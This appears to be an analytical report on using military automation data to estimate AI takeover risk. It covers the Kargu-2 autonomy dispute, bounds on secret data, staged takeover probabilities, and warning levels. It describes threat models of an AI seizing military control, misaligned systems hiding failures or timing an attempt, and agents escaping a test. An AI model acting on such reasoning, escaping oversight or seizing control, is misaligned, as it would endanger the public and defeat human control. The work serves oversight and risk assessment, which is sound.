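The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) updates its database of major arms transfers every year. It leaves out uncrewed aircraft under 20 kilograms and, like the UN register, most weapons that countries make for themselves. Neither records how a weapon operates. SIPRI researchers studied that separately in 2017 and counted at least 49 deployed systems that could find and attack targets without human help. Their count is nearly ten years old, so it is useful mainly as a baseline.

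### The Kargu-2 dispute

The UN panel also started the continuing dispute over the autonomy grade of the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone. Its report described retreating fighters in Libya as "hunted down and remotely engaged" by drones or by autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2. It said these weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" to an operator. Many news stories followed, including the New York Times' *A.I. Drone May Have Acted on Its Own in Attacking Fighters* (2021).

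The panel did not state that any Kargu-2 had attacked while disconnected, or that one had killed anyone. It cites an infographic for the drone. The sources it lists for that part of the report range from confidential military contacts to social media commentary, so readers can't check how it knew what the software was set to do.

The denials are no easier to check. STM denied that its drone had attacked autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. Anonymous Turkish military sources told Al-Monitor (2021) that the Kargu-2 had flown in Libya several times and had both autonomous and manual modes. They said it had used autonomy only to reach the target area, where operators decided whether to strike. Ismail Demir, then Turkey's head of defence procurement, contradicted them about the flight in TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*, saying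 that people controlled it as well as the strike. He added that Turkey could technically field an autonomous version.

Video would not have shown whether a pilot or the software chose the target, because the dive looks the same either way. *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a Red Cross teaching case by Rešlová, reproduces a news article in which the weapons researcher Zachary Kallenborn says that an observer could not tell an autonomous Kargu-2 from one under manual control. He thought the panel's wording "heavily implies" autonomous use. Jack McDonald of King's College London was more sceptical, and pointed out that howitzers and long-range missiles were also used, making it hard to attribute casualties to any one weapon.

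Brochures are also weak evidence of whether weapons attack without human approval. STM advertises swarms of drones that find and rank targets and "execute coordinated swarm attacks autonomously". This is compatible with its denial about Libya, because a customer may never have switched on a capability that STM sold. "Autonomously" might also describe only how the drones coordinate after a person has approved the attack.

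The best evidence would be a log from the drone or its control station recording when a person or software selected the target. Recordings of radio traffic would help less. A command link that stayed live until impact would suggest a pilot, but the lack of one would not prove autonomy, since a pilot could have marked the target earlier.

Databases can omit this uncertainty. The OECD's *AI-Powered KARGU Drones Deployed and Exported for Lethal Military Use* (2025), an incident monitor entry with an AI-generated summary, describes the drone as capable of lethal strikes without direct human control and doesn't mention the dispute. The AI Incident Database, a separate project, includes "allegedly" in its title for the Libyan case. An analyst using either database should add a column for the quality of the evidence, from a recovered log down to an anonymous claim.

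### Putting limits on the hidden share

An analyst can still calculate how far the missing data could change a result. Suppose a force has 100 types of weapon, public evidence is good enough to grade 40 of them, and 10 of those 40 are autonomous. The autonomous share of all 100 types is then between 10 per cent, if none of the other 60 is autonomous, and 70 per cent, if all of them are. In general, if there are *N* types, of which *a* are known to be autonomous and *u* are ungraded, the share lies between *a*/*N* and (*a* + *u*)/*N*.

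The visible rate is 10 out of 40, or 25 per cent. A range of 60 points is not much use, but it accurately reflects what is unknown, and only better data or an assumption about the ungraded systems can narrow it.

| Assumption about the 60 ungraded systems | Autonomous share of all 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 10–70% |
| At least as likely to be autonomous as the visible ones | 25–70% |
| Between half and twice as likely | 18–40% |
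| Exactly as likely | 25% |

The 40 weapons are not a random sample, so the usual statistical range of about 15 to 35 per cent isn't justified. Analysts can grade a weapon because its maker exports it, because it crashed somewhere accessible, or because people are arguing about it. Governments have most reason to hide their most advanced weapons, which would make the rate among ungraded weapons higher. But few people write about the autonomy of an ordinary mortar, which would make it lower.

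Counts of recovered wreckage can also understate the share of drones that are autonomous. If an army launches 900 piloted drones and 100 autonomous ones, and jamming brings down 30 per cent of the piloted drones intact but only 5 per cent of the autonomous ones, investigators would recover 270 piloted drones and five autonomous ones. They would estimate the autonomous share at under 2 per cent, when it was really 10 per cent.

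Counting weapons instead of types may narrow the range without any guess about the hidden rate, because mass production is hard to conceal. If the 40 visible types make up 90,000 of the force's 100,000 weapons, and the autonomous types among them account for 2,000, the autonomous share lies between 2 and 12 per cent. This range depends on a decent estimate of the total, as does the one in the original example, which would widen to 8–75 per cent if there were another 20 types unknown to outsiders.

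Comparisons over time also need to allow for the types that analysts cannot grade. Suppose that a year later analysts can grade 60 of the 100 types and find that 20 are autonomous. The number known to be autonomous has doubled, but the new range, 20 to 60 per cent, lies entirely inside the old one, so the true share may have risen, fallen or stayed the same. Following the original 40 types separately would show whether any of them had changed.

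### Secrecy and cleared overseers

There are good reasons to keep some of this data secret. An enemy who knew which drones needed a radio link would know which ones to jam, and one who knew what a weapon's software looked for could build better decoys. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Lawrence and a colleague that an adversary might also piece together a secret from separately declassified items.

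Takeover risk is another reason to keep some data secret. A full list of the people a force can't operate without would be the most valuable dataset for measuring human leverage, but a plotter or a hostile AI could use it to work out whom to bribe, threaten or replace. Publishing the number of such people, without their names, jobs or workplaces, would keep most of the dataset's value for measuring leverage.

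Much of the present secrecy protects very little, however. The Pentagon conceded in its August notice that officials often over-classify, and it estimated the backlog of paper documents at roughly 140 million pages. Wallin thinks the vast majority of the information isn't especially sensitive. In October the Pentagon ordered a trial of AI software for classification work. If the trial succeeds, the software is to become the single reference for the department's original classification decisions, which only specially designated officials have made until now. Deciding what overseers may see would then be another automated function to track, and it would affect the evidence available on all the others.

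Overseers with security clearances, such as GAO's auditors, can examine what the public can't. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes GAO's October report, in which officials made an admission they seldom volunteer, that AI projects don't always closely follow the Pentagon's own guidelines. The projects GAO surveyed included target-recognition weapons.

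Several bills would give overseers more information. U.S. Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed have introduced the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, which would set requirements for reviewing and verifying autonomous weapons, but would also set a policy on "maximizing autonomy". The Senate's defence bill, besides creating a record of failures, would make the Pentagon assess how AI use affects the "retention of essential warfighter skills", according to the Arms Control Association. That assessment could provide rare official evidence of reliance on AI, since people who have lost a skill can't take over again from a machine.

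Overseers mostly see the lists that the Pentagon sends them, so it would be better to let cleared inspectors choose weapons at random. If they examined 20 of the 60 hidden types in the example and found five to be autonomous, the range for the whole force would narrow from 10–70 per cent to roughly 16–34 per cent. The inspectors could publish that range without naming any weapon, but they should do so no more than once a year, because a change in the figure the week after a secret test would reveal the test.

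## Turning the indicators into an estimate of takeover risk

The earlier steps give an analyst about nine readings in different units, most of them ranges. No formula turns these into a probability of AI takeover, but the analyst can combine them in a way that suits a particular threshold and then ask how much they would change an attacker's chances.

### Averages and weakest links

Suppose a force has five functions that, after a year without people, would run at 95, 90, 90, 80 and 0 per cent of their normal output. (In the removal test, each reading is 1 minus H.) If the fifth function is making ammunition, the minimum, zero, is a better guide to how much the force depends on people than the average, 71 per cent, which suggests it hardly needs them. Without people, the force would run out of ammunition.

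The generalised mean covers the range between the two:

M = ((x₁^p + x₂^p + … + xₙ^p) ÷ n)^(1/p)

Each x is one function's reading, and p sets how much the low readings count. When p is 1, M is the ordinary average. Lowering p moves M towards the minimum reading, and raising it moves M towards the maximum. The formula is undefined at p = 0, where the geometric mean replaces it.

| p | Name | Last function at 0% | Last function at 5% |
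|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Average | 71% | 72% |
| 0.5 | – | 57% | 64% |
| 0 | Geometric mean | 0% | 50% |
| −1 | Harmonic mean | 0% | 20% |
| Minus infinity | Minimum | 0% | 5% |

A function counts as adequate once it retains any of its output without people. The last inadequate function therefore passes the threshold when it rises from 0 to 5 per cent, even though 5 per cent is still far too little to sustain the force. The same rise adds one point to the average and 50 points to the geometric mean.

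The right rule depends on the threshold.

| Threshold | Rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Partial control of the force | Maximum | One large autonomous force may be enough, whatever the others are like |
| Adequacy or the 25 per cent line, for a whole force | Minimum | The force stops when any necessary function stops |
| Small human headcount | Sum | The workers needed in each function add up |
| Self-sufficient AI | Minimum over the whole supply chain | One missing link stops the growth |
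| Gradual disempowerment | Weighted average | Each post where people can refuse gives them some influence |

Intermediate values of p suit functions that can partly replace one another, as when surveillance drones stand in for foot patrols. Nobody seems to have estimated p for an armed force, so an analyst who uses an intermediate value should also publish the average and the minimum.

The minimum should include only the functions that matter in the period. Over three days the force can rely on its stocks, so ammunition production is left out and the minimum of the other four functions is 80 per cent. Over a 100-day occupation with 30 days of ammunition in store, the reading for ammunition production becomes 30 per cent.

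The minimum also tends to be too low when the readings are noisy, because the lowest reading is likely to be one that error has pushed down. If five functions each had a true value of 80 per cent and each reading had a typical error of 10 points, the lowest reading would average about 68 per cent.

### From readings to a chance of success

Takeover risk over some period, such as the next ten years, is the chance that AI systems attempt a takeover multiplied by the chance that the attempt succeeds. Military automation mainly affects the chance of success. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) uses a similar formula for AI-assisted attacks, multiplying the number of attempts a year by the chance of success and the expected harm. It calculates the chance of success by splitting an attack into stages and multiplying the chances of passing each one, given that the attacker has passed the earlier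 ones.

A military takeover might have three stages. The chances here are assumptions.

| Stage | Most relevant reading | Little automation | Much automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain control of enough weapons | Network authority and concentration | 20% | 50% |
| Use them before others can respond | Local balance of forces | 50% | 75% |
| Keep them working and supplied for years | Headcount, repair and production | 50% | 80% |
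| All three | – | 5% | 30% |

The product of the stages' probabilities can't be higher than the lowest of them. If the chance of keeping the weapons supplied were 5 per cent, the whole attempt would have at most a 5 per cent chance of success, however well the AI did at hacking. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* makes the same point about attacks with physical steps, where AI may help a great deal with the informational stages without much raising the chance of success. It also warns against multiplying too simply. If there are several ways to pass a stage, such as hacking the weapons or bribing an official, the analyst needs the chance that at least one works, because using only one understates the risk.

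The stage probabilities have to come from people's judgement. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) ties that judgement to a measurement. The estimator supposes that a certain benchmark task is the hardest that an AI model can solve consistently, then estimates how often attackers with that model would succeed at one step, giving a lowest and highest plausible rate before settling on a figure. A military version of the question could be: "If autonomous units made up 12 per cent of the forces near the capital, how likely is it that whoever controlled them could keep everyone else away for a week?"

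### How much the indicators can matter

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of an attempt. If automation raises military success from 5 to 30 per cent, takeover risk rises from 0.5 to 3 per cent, or sixfold. But an AI might also succeed without using the armed forces. If another route works 20 per cent of the time, independently of the first, the chance that at least one works rises from 24 to 44 per cent:

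1 − (0.95 × 0.80) = 0.24 and 1 − (0.70 × 0.80) = 0.44

Takeover risk then rises only from 2.4 to 4.4 per cent.

| Chance that the other route succeeds | Risk before | Risk after | Risk multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50% | 3.00% | 6.0 |
| 20% | 2.40% | 4.40% | 1.8 |
| 50% | 5.25% | 6.50% | 1.2 |
| 90% | 9.05% | 9.30% | 1.03 |

How much these indicators matter therefore depends on how likely the reader thinks persuasion, biological threats and the other non-military routes are to work. A reader who thinks they would nearly always work can largely ignore military automation, while one who thinks they would usually fail should treat it as one of the main things to watch. Assuming that the routes are independent understates the risk in one respect, because an automated army also makes persuasion more rewarding. If the other route's chance of success also rose from 20 to 25 per cent,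 the final risk would be about 4.8 per cent.

The chance of an attempt may not stay at 10 per cent either. *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts*, a working paper, counts 491 coup attempts, of which 245 succeeded. It argues that because attempts are rare but succeed so often, plotters must mostly act when they expect to win. An AI able to hide its aims could also wait for good odds. If better odds doubled the chance of an attempt to 20 per cent, the risk in the case with no other route would rise from 0.5 per cent to 6 per cent, rather than to 3 per cent.

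Research on coups is divided about whether making success harder deters attempts. Many rulers keep a second armed body, such as a presidential guard, to block a coup by the army, a practice called "counterbalancing". The political scientist Erica De Bruin told Hamilton College that counterbalancing makes coups less likely to succeed but doesn't deter soldiers from trying, and can provoke them. *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état*, which models attempts and outcomes together for 1961 to 2000, found that counterbalancing does deter attempts. An analyst should probably estimate takeover risk both with and without a deterrent effect.

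In *Preventing Coups d'état*, De Bruin (2018) found that counterbalancing defeats coups mainly by giving some soldiers a reason to resist, and much less by making it hard for different forces to coordinate. Forethought's advice to buy military AI from several suppliers relies more on making coordination hard, because machines have no careers or loyalties to defend. Rival AI systems may therefore protect a government less than the history of human forces suggests, unless their designers build them to oppose an unlawful seizure of power.

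War could raise both terms at once. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) hypothesizes that conflicts not fought between great powers make people more likely to deploy misaligned AI systems, and to give those systems dangerous powers when mistakes are hard to notice. It does not quantify the effect. But wars also speed up military automation, so when the readings rise during a war, the chance of an attempt may rise too.

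### Carrying the data bounds through

Because of secrecy, most indicator readings are ranges, so the estimate of risk should be a range too. Suppose the autonomous share of the forces near a capital is between 2 and 12 per cent, and a panel puts the chance of military success at 5 per cent if the share is 2 per cent and 30 per cent if it is 12. The panel is also unsure about the other inputs.

| Input allowed to vary | Its range | Resulting takeover risk |
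|---|---|---|
| Military success | 5–30% | 2.4–4.4% |
| Success by another route | 5–40% | 1.9–4.9% |
| Chance of an attempt | 2–20% | 0.6–6.4% |
| All three | As above | 0.2–11.6% |

Each of the first three rows varies one input and holds the others fixed, at 15 per cent for military success, 20 per cent for the other route and 10 per cent for an attempt. The last row combines the extremes of all three inputs, so its range is wider than the analyst's real uncertainty unless the inputs tend to be high or low together.

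In this example, uncertainty about whether an AI would attempt a takeover accounts for more of the range than the missing military data do. Even if the Pentagon released all its data and the probability of military success turned out to be exactly 15 per cent, the full range for takeover risk would still run from 0.4 to 9.8 per cent.

A comparison between two years is easier to defend than either year's estimate, because the chance of an attempt cancels out if it hasn't changed. If the chance of success by another route is 20 per cent, a rise in the chance of military success from 5 to 30 per cent multiplies the risk by 1.8, whether the chance of an attempt is 1 per cent or 50. If the other route's chance could be anywhere from 5 to 40 per cent, the same rise multiplies the risk by between 1.3 and 3.4. It is more useful to tell a legislator that the risk has risen by at least a third than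 that it is between 0.2 and 11.6 per cent.

### Setting warning levels

Analysts should set warning levels before they see the readings, and far enough from the danger threshold to leave time for a response. If an indicator becomes dangerous at 10 per cent, its value doubles every year and a response takes two years, the warning level has to be 2.5 per cent. If danger begins when AI systems need only 5,000 people, that number halves every year and a response takes three years, the warning level has to be 40,000.

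Each level also needs an agreed response. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 111 people, most of them current or former US officials. Thirty-nine per cent were confident that reliable warning signs would come before AI with human-level abilities in all domains, and 39 per cent were sceptical. In their written answers, respondents agreed that no framework or process exists for turning a warning sign into a decision.

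The levels in this table are assumptions, meant to show the form.

| Reading | Early warning | Alarm | Response agreed for an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest autonomous force under one controller, as a share of all forces within a day's travel | 2.5% | 10% | Divide control between two authorities |
| People whom AI systems cannot do without | 40,000 | 5,000 | Stop automating the remaining jobs |
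| Planted unlawful targets that reviewers catch | Below 90% | Below 70% | Add a second, separate review |
| Longest run of a munitions line with nobody present | One week | One month | Cut remote access to the machines |

An early warning could lead to a less drastic response than an alarm would, such as an inspection. The warning should be issued when the worse end of a reading's range crosses the alarm level, and the alarm when the whole range has crossed it. Under that rule alone, a government could prevent an alarm indefinitely by keeping its data secret. To give ministries a reason to disclose, a reading could also count as an alarm if its worse end stays beyond the alarm level for two years and the government has done nothing to narrow the range.

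A more sensitive warning level catches more real dangers but also raises more false alarms. Suppose that of 1,000 yearly readings from different forces, ten come from forces in real danger.

| Level | Real dangers caught | Real dangers missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 9 | 1 | 99 | 8% |
| Strict | 5 | 5 | 10 | 33% |

The strict level misses four more dangers than the sensitive level but produces 89 fewer false alarms. The sensitive level is therefore better if a miss is more than about 22 times as harmful as a false alarm.

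Coup forecasters face the same problem, since coups are rare too. Predictive Heuristics' *How are coups measured?* scores its test forecasts for 2010 to 2019 in two ways. The ROC curve compares the share of real cases caught with the share of safe cases wrongly flagged. The sensitive level would do very well on this measure, catching 90 per cent of real cases and wrongly flagging 10 per cent of safe ones. The precision-recall curve compares the share of real cases caught with the share of alarms that are real, and would show that 92 per cent of the sensitive level's alarms are false.

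Even though a takeover might be permanent, treating a miss as infinitely bad would mean sounding the alarm all the time, and officials stop listening to an alarm that is always on. False alarms can also do harm, for example if one country disables its drones while its rival keeps flying them. Using mildly disruptive responses at low alert levels and more disruptive ones at high levels avoids much of this problem.

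### Published estimates

Forecasters and researchers published many estimates of catastrophic AI risk in 2025 and 2026, but hardly any of them measure AI takeover specifically. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some people who quote a probability of "doom" mean human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society.

Daniel Kokotajlo's risk estimates are among the highest. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, recorded in July 2026, he said that loss of control was more likely than not if the present race continued. Even under his preferred plan, a verified slowdown agreed between the United States and China, he put total catastrophe at about 15 per cent. His organisation, the AI Futures Project, also published a worked example with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe at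 full speed, falling to about 40 per cent if outside assessors judged each company's risk and the government capped it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which uses those figures in its model, describes them as judgements and also runs a case with 25 per cent.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 that asked experts and experienced forecasters to estimate the chance of an AI-related catastrophe in which more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compared language models' answers with those 1,321 AI researchers gave to the same question in 2023.

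| Who made the estimate | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Loss of control if the race continues | Over 50% |
| AI Futures Project | Catastrophe at full speed | 75% |
| National security respondents | AI operates outside human control within ten years | 33% (median) |
| Expert panel | AI-related catastrophe by 2100, slow AI progress | 2% (median) |
| Expert panel | AI-related catastrophe by 2100, rapid AI progress | 10% (median) |
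| AI researchers | Existential catastrophe from AI | 5% (median) |
| Language models | Existential catastrophe from AI | 10% (mean) |

The human estimates varied widely around their medians. The middle half of the national security respondents' estimates ranged from 15 to 75 per cent, and the middle 90 per cent of the AI researchers' estimates ranged from 0 to 70 per cent. The language models agreed much more closely, but they were trained on overlapping collections of human writing, so their agreement adds little evidence. More expensive models gave higher estimates.

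The national security figure probably covers much more than takeover. When Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked the same people about an AI-caused catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050, only 26 per cent gave it a probability of 10 per cent or higher. Either most respondents thought AI could escape control without killing that many people, or they were counting smaller failures, such as an agent that breaks out of a test. The sample was also recruited through professional networks, which may have over-represented people who already worry about AI.

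None of these estimates appears to use a measure of military automation as an input. The Forecasting Research Institute varied the speed of AI progress, and its panel named autonomous or AI-assisted military systems as a likely source of smaller disasters, behind infrastructure errors and cyberattacks. The national security survey covered military AI in a separate section, where 62 per cent of respondents ranked decisions that outpace human command among their top three concerns. The survey didn't link that concern to the probability of losing control.

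This gap would be fairly easy to fill. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts judged a catastrophe by 2100 to be five times as likely under rapid AI progress as under slow progress. A survey could use the same method with AI progress held fixed, asking about a world in which machines do 5 per cent of military work without people and another in which they do 50 per cent. If the two answers were nearly the same, it would imply that most experts think most of the risk comes from the other routes.

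### No past cases

No AI takeover has ever happened, so nobody can check whether the estimates are accurate. The absence of takeovers is also only weak evidence that the risk is low. Ten years without one would rule out, at 95 per cent confidence, only a yearly probability above about 26 per cent. Nobody would be publishing risk estimates after a successful takeover, so the record available to analysts will never include one.

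Parts of the estimate can be tested even if the whole can't. Coups are the closest cases for the military stages. An analyst could reconstruct the local balance of forces for past attempts, using only what was known beforehand, and see whether it predicted which ones succeeded. If the balance didn't predict success with human soldiers, there would be little reason to trust it for machines. *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état* found that the characteristics of the military mattered far more to coups than economic influences did, which gives some encouragement. In a book review from PRIO, the peace research institute in Oslo, the reviewer wanted to know how De Bruin's results on coup success would change with other measures of counterbalancing. Anyone testing the local balance should try several definitions for the same reason.

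The raw success rate of coups is a poor substitute for such a test. About half of recorded attempts succeed, but the data omit plots that never led to an attempt. The bar for success is also low. The political scientists Powell and Thyne count a coup as successful in their dataset if the plotters hold power for at least seven days, while an AI takeover has to last.

Research on forecasting coups suggests that military indicators might identify which countries are exposed to a takeover without giving a date. Cebotari, Chueca-Montuenga and colleagues (2024), in *Political Fragility*, built a model at the International Monetary Fund that gave a high probability to most of the coups of 2020 to 2023, none of which were in the data used to build it. Ward and Beger (2017), in *Where are coups most likely to occur in 2017?*, say that the exact timing is generally hard to anticipate. Predictive Heuristics'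 *Taking stock of the risk of coups d'etat in 2017* (2017) found that when separate models estimate attempts, successes and failures, the probabilities of success and failure don't sum to the probability of an attempt. The same panel should therefore estimate the chance of an attempt and the chance of success within one model.

Since 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has studied "precursors", near misses in which a fault at a power plant could have damaged the reactor's core if other things had also gone wrong. Its engineers estimate how likely each fault was to end in core damage and track the results over time. A military version would do the same for unauthorised actions by software. Five incidents in a year, each with a one in 1,000 chance of ending in the lasting loss of a unit, would add up to a risk of about 0.5 per cent for the year.

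The July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face might belong on such a list. An engineer would have to work out how many more safeguards stood between those agents and anything dangerous. Nuclear engineers can do this because they have detailed models of how a reactor fails, but no comparable model exists for military AI. Misaligned systems might also hide their failures, as Kokotajlo warns, so a falling number of incidents could mean that the systems fail less often or that they have become better at hiding it.

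Contained experiments can supply some of the missing cases, although misbehaviour in a simulation is very different from taking over an army. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) describes a small study of whether a score taken in advance predicts how AI models behave in simulated failures, such as hiding a secondary goal or cooperating with other AI systems to get around restrictions.

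Some safety researchers would not use probabilities here. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) reports that, according to part of the literature, methods based on the failure of individual components cannot handle loss of control in complex systems that include AI. STPA, one of the suggested alternatives, maps who or what controls each process and looks for cases where giving, omitting or mistiming a command would be unsafe. It would be good at finding routes that the three-stage table leaves out. But a government couldn't use it to judge whether last year's purchases had made matters worse, so the two methods seem more useful together.

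### Forces that manage the measure

If a reading above a threshold can trigger a response that armed forces want to avoid, they will try to keep the reading below it. A ministry facing an alarm at 10 per cent might keep the autonomous share of its force at 9.9 per cent, or assign a clerk to every machine as a nominal reviewer.

Fujimoto and Benz explain how nuclear arms control dealt with cheating. Two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, looked the same from outside, but a treaty banned only the SS-20. Inspectors told them apart by the neutrons coming from their warheads, and trained experts on either side could check these measurements. Fujimoto and Benz say AI has no equivalent, because methods for examining the inside of a neural network are not yet conclusive.

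That is a serious problem for any indicator that depends on what a model would do. Most of the indicators here are easier to check, such as how many people work a shift, how many planted targets the reviewers catch, and what a drone does when testers cut its radio link. A ministry can fake these too, but that takes more people and effort than rewriting a definition. Inspectors can make faking harder by arriving unannounced and changing which measures they check. If several forces are just below the same warning level, that is also a reason to look more closely.

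Some attempts to lower an indicator would help. A ministry that did so by hiring mechanics and reviewers who could actually stop the work would restore part of the human check. Attempts are dangerous when they change only the paperwork and leave machines in control.

### Whether superintelligence would make arsenals irrelevant

According to this objection, an AI far more intelligent than any person would not bother with existing weapons. Forethought expects that advanced AI could put orders of magnitude more labour into military research than the whole world does today, and so develop new weapons quickly. Cotra and Lee disagree about how quickly such systems would discover radically new technology. Cotra finds it hard to give a very low probability to her scenario of small self-replicating machines. If she is right, counts of drones and mechanics in 2026 are a poor measure of the danger.

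Lee replies that intelligence may not remove the physical obstacles quickly. Engineers can build aircraft that outdo birds in some respects, but they are nowhere close to building one that is as energy-efficient as a bird and can land on a branch. He thinks matching what living bodies do might require a different kind of technology, which could take decades to develop.

The calculation can also include this objection. Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that arsenals are irrelevant, in which case an attempt succeeds 90 per cent of the time whatever the indicators show. In the other 60 per cent, automation raises the chance of success from 24 to 44 per cent, as before. If the chance of an attempt is 10 per cent, automation raises the total risk from 5.0 to 6.2 per cent. The indicators then account for a fairly small part of the risk, but 1.2 percentage points is still a lot of risk for governments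 to be able to influence through what they buy.

Timing is another reason to use the indicators. AI systems well short of superintelligence will come first, and any that tried to take over would have to use existing weapons and workers. Even Kokotajlo, who expects AI to fully automate AI research by about the end of 2028, says hard power would eventually lie with robot armies under superintelligent command, and someone would have to build those armies first.
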